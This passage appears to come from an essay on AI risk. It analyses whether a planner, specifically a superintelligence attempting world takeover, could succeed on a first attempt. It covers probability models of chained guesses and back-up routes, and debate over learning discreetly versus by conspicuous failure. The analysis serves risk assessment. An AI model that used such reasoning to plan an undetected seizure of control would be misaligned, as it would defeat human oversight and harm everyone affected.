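*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes a workshop exercise based on this principle. A metal ball will roll down a toy ramp and off a table, and participants have to place a cup on the floor where it will land. They may take measurements and test parts of the run, but they get only one full attempt.

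In the post's lightly fictionalised account, a participant called Alison calculates the ball's speed from the height of the ramp. She accounts for the energy that goes into making the ball spin, but assumes without checking that the ramp's flexibility can't matter much. The ball misses the cup. Another participant, Robert, measures the ball's speed at the bottom of the ramp from a video. He then needs only school physics to calculate where it will land, and after a last-minute adjustment of half an inch, it hits the cup.

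Robert never finds out how much the ramp bends or how much friction slows the ball, but he doesn't need to once he knows the final speed. That one well-chosen measurement reflects the combined effect of several unknowns, including any he hadn't thought of.

In an online discussion of the exercise, its organiser estimated that the overall success rate was about 5–15% and that half of the successes were luck. Only around four people measured the speed from video, and about half of them succeeded. One reader thought that letting the ball roll all the way down the ramp was close to cheating. Success on a first attempt seems to depend a good deal on which rehearsals the planner is allowed.

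### Chains of guesses and alternative routes

If a plan needs n independent guesses to all be right, and each is right with probability p, the plan succeeds with probability p^n.

| Guesses that must all be right | 95% sure of each | 99% sure of each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

The planner must be about 99.9% sure of each of its 100 guesses to have a 90% chance of success. The 43 questions described above would be enough to find every mistake, and if the planner could correct them all, its chance of success would rise from under 1% to nearly 100%.

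That assumes the questions are harmless. If each one has a 5% chance of ruining the plan, the chance of asking all 43 without ruining it is only 11%. Checking a single guess is worthwhile only if the check is less likely to ruin the plan than the guess is to be wrong.

Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If a plan has ten independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, and any one is enough, it succeeds with probability

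1 − 0.7^10 = 97%.

This approach also depends on failed attempts doing no harm. If the planner tries the routes in turn and each failure has a 20% chance of ruining all the remaining routes, the overall chance of success falls to 68%.

Whether the guesses or routes are independent is just as important. If the plan needs all 20 guesses to be right, and each is 95% likely to be right, it has a 36% chance of success when the guesses are independent. If they all rest on one assumption, such as that a certain rulebook is still in force, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance rises to 95%. But if ten alternative routes all rest on one assumption, nine of them are useless as back-ups, because all ten fail if the assumption is wrong.

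The middle column of the next table gives cases in between. For the guesses, a shared assumption has a 97% chance of holding, and the rest of the risk is separate for each guess. For the routes, the shared assumption has a 50% chance of holding, and if it does, each route has a 60% chance of working.

| Plan | Independent errors | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 guesses, all needed, each 95% likely | 36% | 64% | 95% |
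| 10 routes, one needed, each 30% likely | 97% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying probabilities to show that a long plan must fail assumes that the errors are independent, and so does relying on ten back-ups to show that a plan must succeed. In the case where the errors are partly shared, adding a hundred more routes wouldn't raise the chance of success above 50%.

Back-up routes can rescue a plan that depends on dozens of uncertain facts, but they help far less when it depends on hundreds, because a route works only if every guess in it is right. If each route needs 20 independent guesses, each with a 95% chance of being right, there is a 99% chance that at least one of ten separate routes works. If each route needs 100 guesses, that chance falls to 6%, and it would take about 117 routes to raise it to 50%.

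### Can thought replace trial and error?

*Limits to Learning*, an online essay, argues that nobody succeeds at an unprecedented undertaking by intelligence alone, and that most of what looks like individual brilliance comes from copying solutions that earlier people found by trial and error. A superintelligence attempting something as new as taking over the world would therefore have to collect the necessary data "by trying and conspicuously failing". The essay argues that collecting the data discreetly would be another new task, which the AI would also have to learn. Large groups of AIs could still accumulate experience over time, so the essay doesn't conclude that people are safe.

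One of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that overtook centuries of human play within days. It did this by playing against itself, with no limit on the number of games, and the simulated games followed exactly the same rules as real ones. No such simulator exists for most of the world. titotal makes a similar comparison in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on molecular machines. An AI can play a hundred thousand games of Go a minute, but a good quantum chemistry simulation can take weeks, and for laboratory work somebody has to order the parts and prepare the samples.

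The essay's historical examples support its conclusion less well. It points out that European explorers starved in the Arctic because they didn't know how the Inuit built shelters and hunted, but the explorers could have learned much of this by asking. The essay also notes that the Moon landings followed long training and many failed rockets, but the first crew to attempt a landing succeeded, after earlier missions had rehearsed nearly every stage. These cases show that people need a lot of data from somewhere, but not that the whole undertaking has to fail first.

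A commenter in the debate about titotal's essay gives the best statement of the opposing view. The commenter imagines 10,000 of the best human engineers and scientists, with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computation and effectively no useful experiments. The commenter gives this team perhaps a 40% chance of working out advanced nanotechnology, and thinks a superintelligence might be even more capable. The commenter also thinks the team could probably build nearly all modern inventions at the first attempt if it had the books of 1900 and plenty of film of the world at that time. In many cases, it would "massively over engineer" the result to make up for the lack of trials.

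An opponent replied by challenging the team to guess how many fingers he was holding behind his back, with a billion years to think but only one guess. More thought won't help the team guess correctly, but it might not need to know the number if it can make a plan that works for any number of fingers. Engineers do the same when they over-engineer a bridge. If the load could be anywhere from one to three tonnes, they don't need the exact figure to build a bridge that can carry ten.

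Safety margins work best when more is always safer, but an extremely strong wing may be too heavy to fly. The commenter thought aeroplanes would be fairly easy to invent from the records of 1900, but the Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. They built a small wind tunnel and tested as many as 200 model wings before they succeeded. A better reader might have avoided part of the problem, since other experimenters had already published a more accurate value for one of the figures. The opponent also objects that modern inventions are a biased sample, because we already know they work.

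In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) argues that even a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computation would not reveal how the human body works. The theory might show that DNA is possible, but not that people are made with it, because that depends on the particular history of life on Earth. He expects a superintelligence to do best by thought alone where accurate theories already include the relevant particulars. For instance, people discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, mostly by thinking.

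On this view, a superintelligence could make a lot of progress by thought alone in mathematics or chip design, but not in learning the habits of a particular office. Nielsen also describes resources as a separate barrier. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson had to build an enormous particle accelerator, however clever they were.

A clever planner can often choose a faster test. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, point out that a civilisation with satellites could have tested general relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks, instead of waiting years for an eclipse. This test is faster but still needs resources, because the satellites would already have to be in place.

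### Facts that are not on the list

*Limits to Learning* is right about a particular plan only if the plan depends on many separate facts that the planner can't look up, check without being noticed, or make irrelevant. Defenders of one-shot success need the plan to depend on few such facts, or to have alternative routes that don't all fail together. They also need the planner to know which facts it lacks, because it can't ask about or allow for something it has never considered.

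Suppose a plan depends on 20 known conditions, each 99% likely to hold, and on three others that the planner has overlooked, each 50% likely to hold. The planner expects an 82% chance of success, but the actual chance is 10%. Asking more questions about the 20 known conditions would make the planner more confident but hardly change the actual chance of success.

Titotal's essay describes theorists who calculated which tool would best place carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The project's only experimental team gave up on diamond after ten months, because the surface was so hard to image that they couldn't have told whether the tool had worked. A specialist might have warned the theorists about this, so a superintelligence that had read the specialists' papers might have foreseen it, but it is harder to say how many other difficulties it would have missed.

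A test of a whole stage, like Robert's video, can reveal overlooked problems without anyone listing them first. If no such rehearsal is possible, a planner can estimate the danger from the history of similar projects. If those projects met an average of two independent fatal surprises each, the chance of meeting none is e^−2, or 14%. Foreseeing half of them would raise that chance to 37%. For a project with no close precedent, the planner would have to guess the average too.
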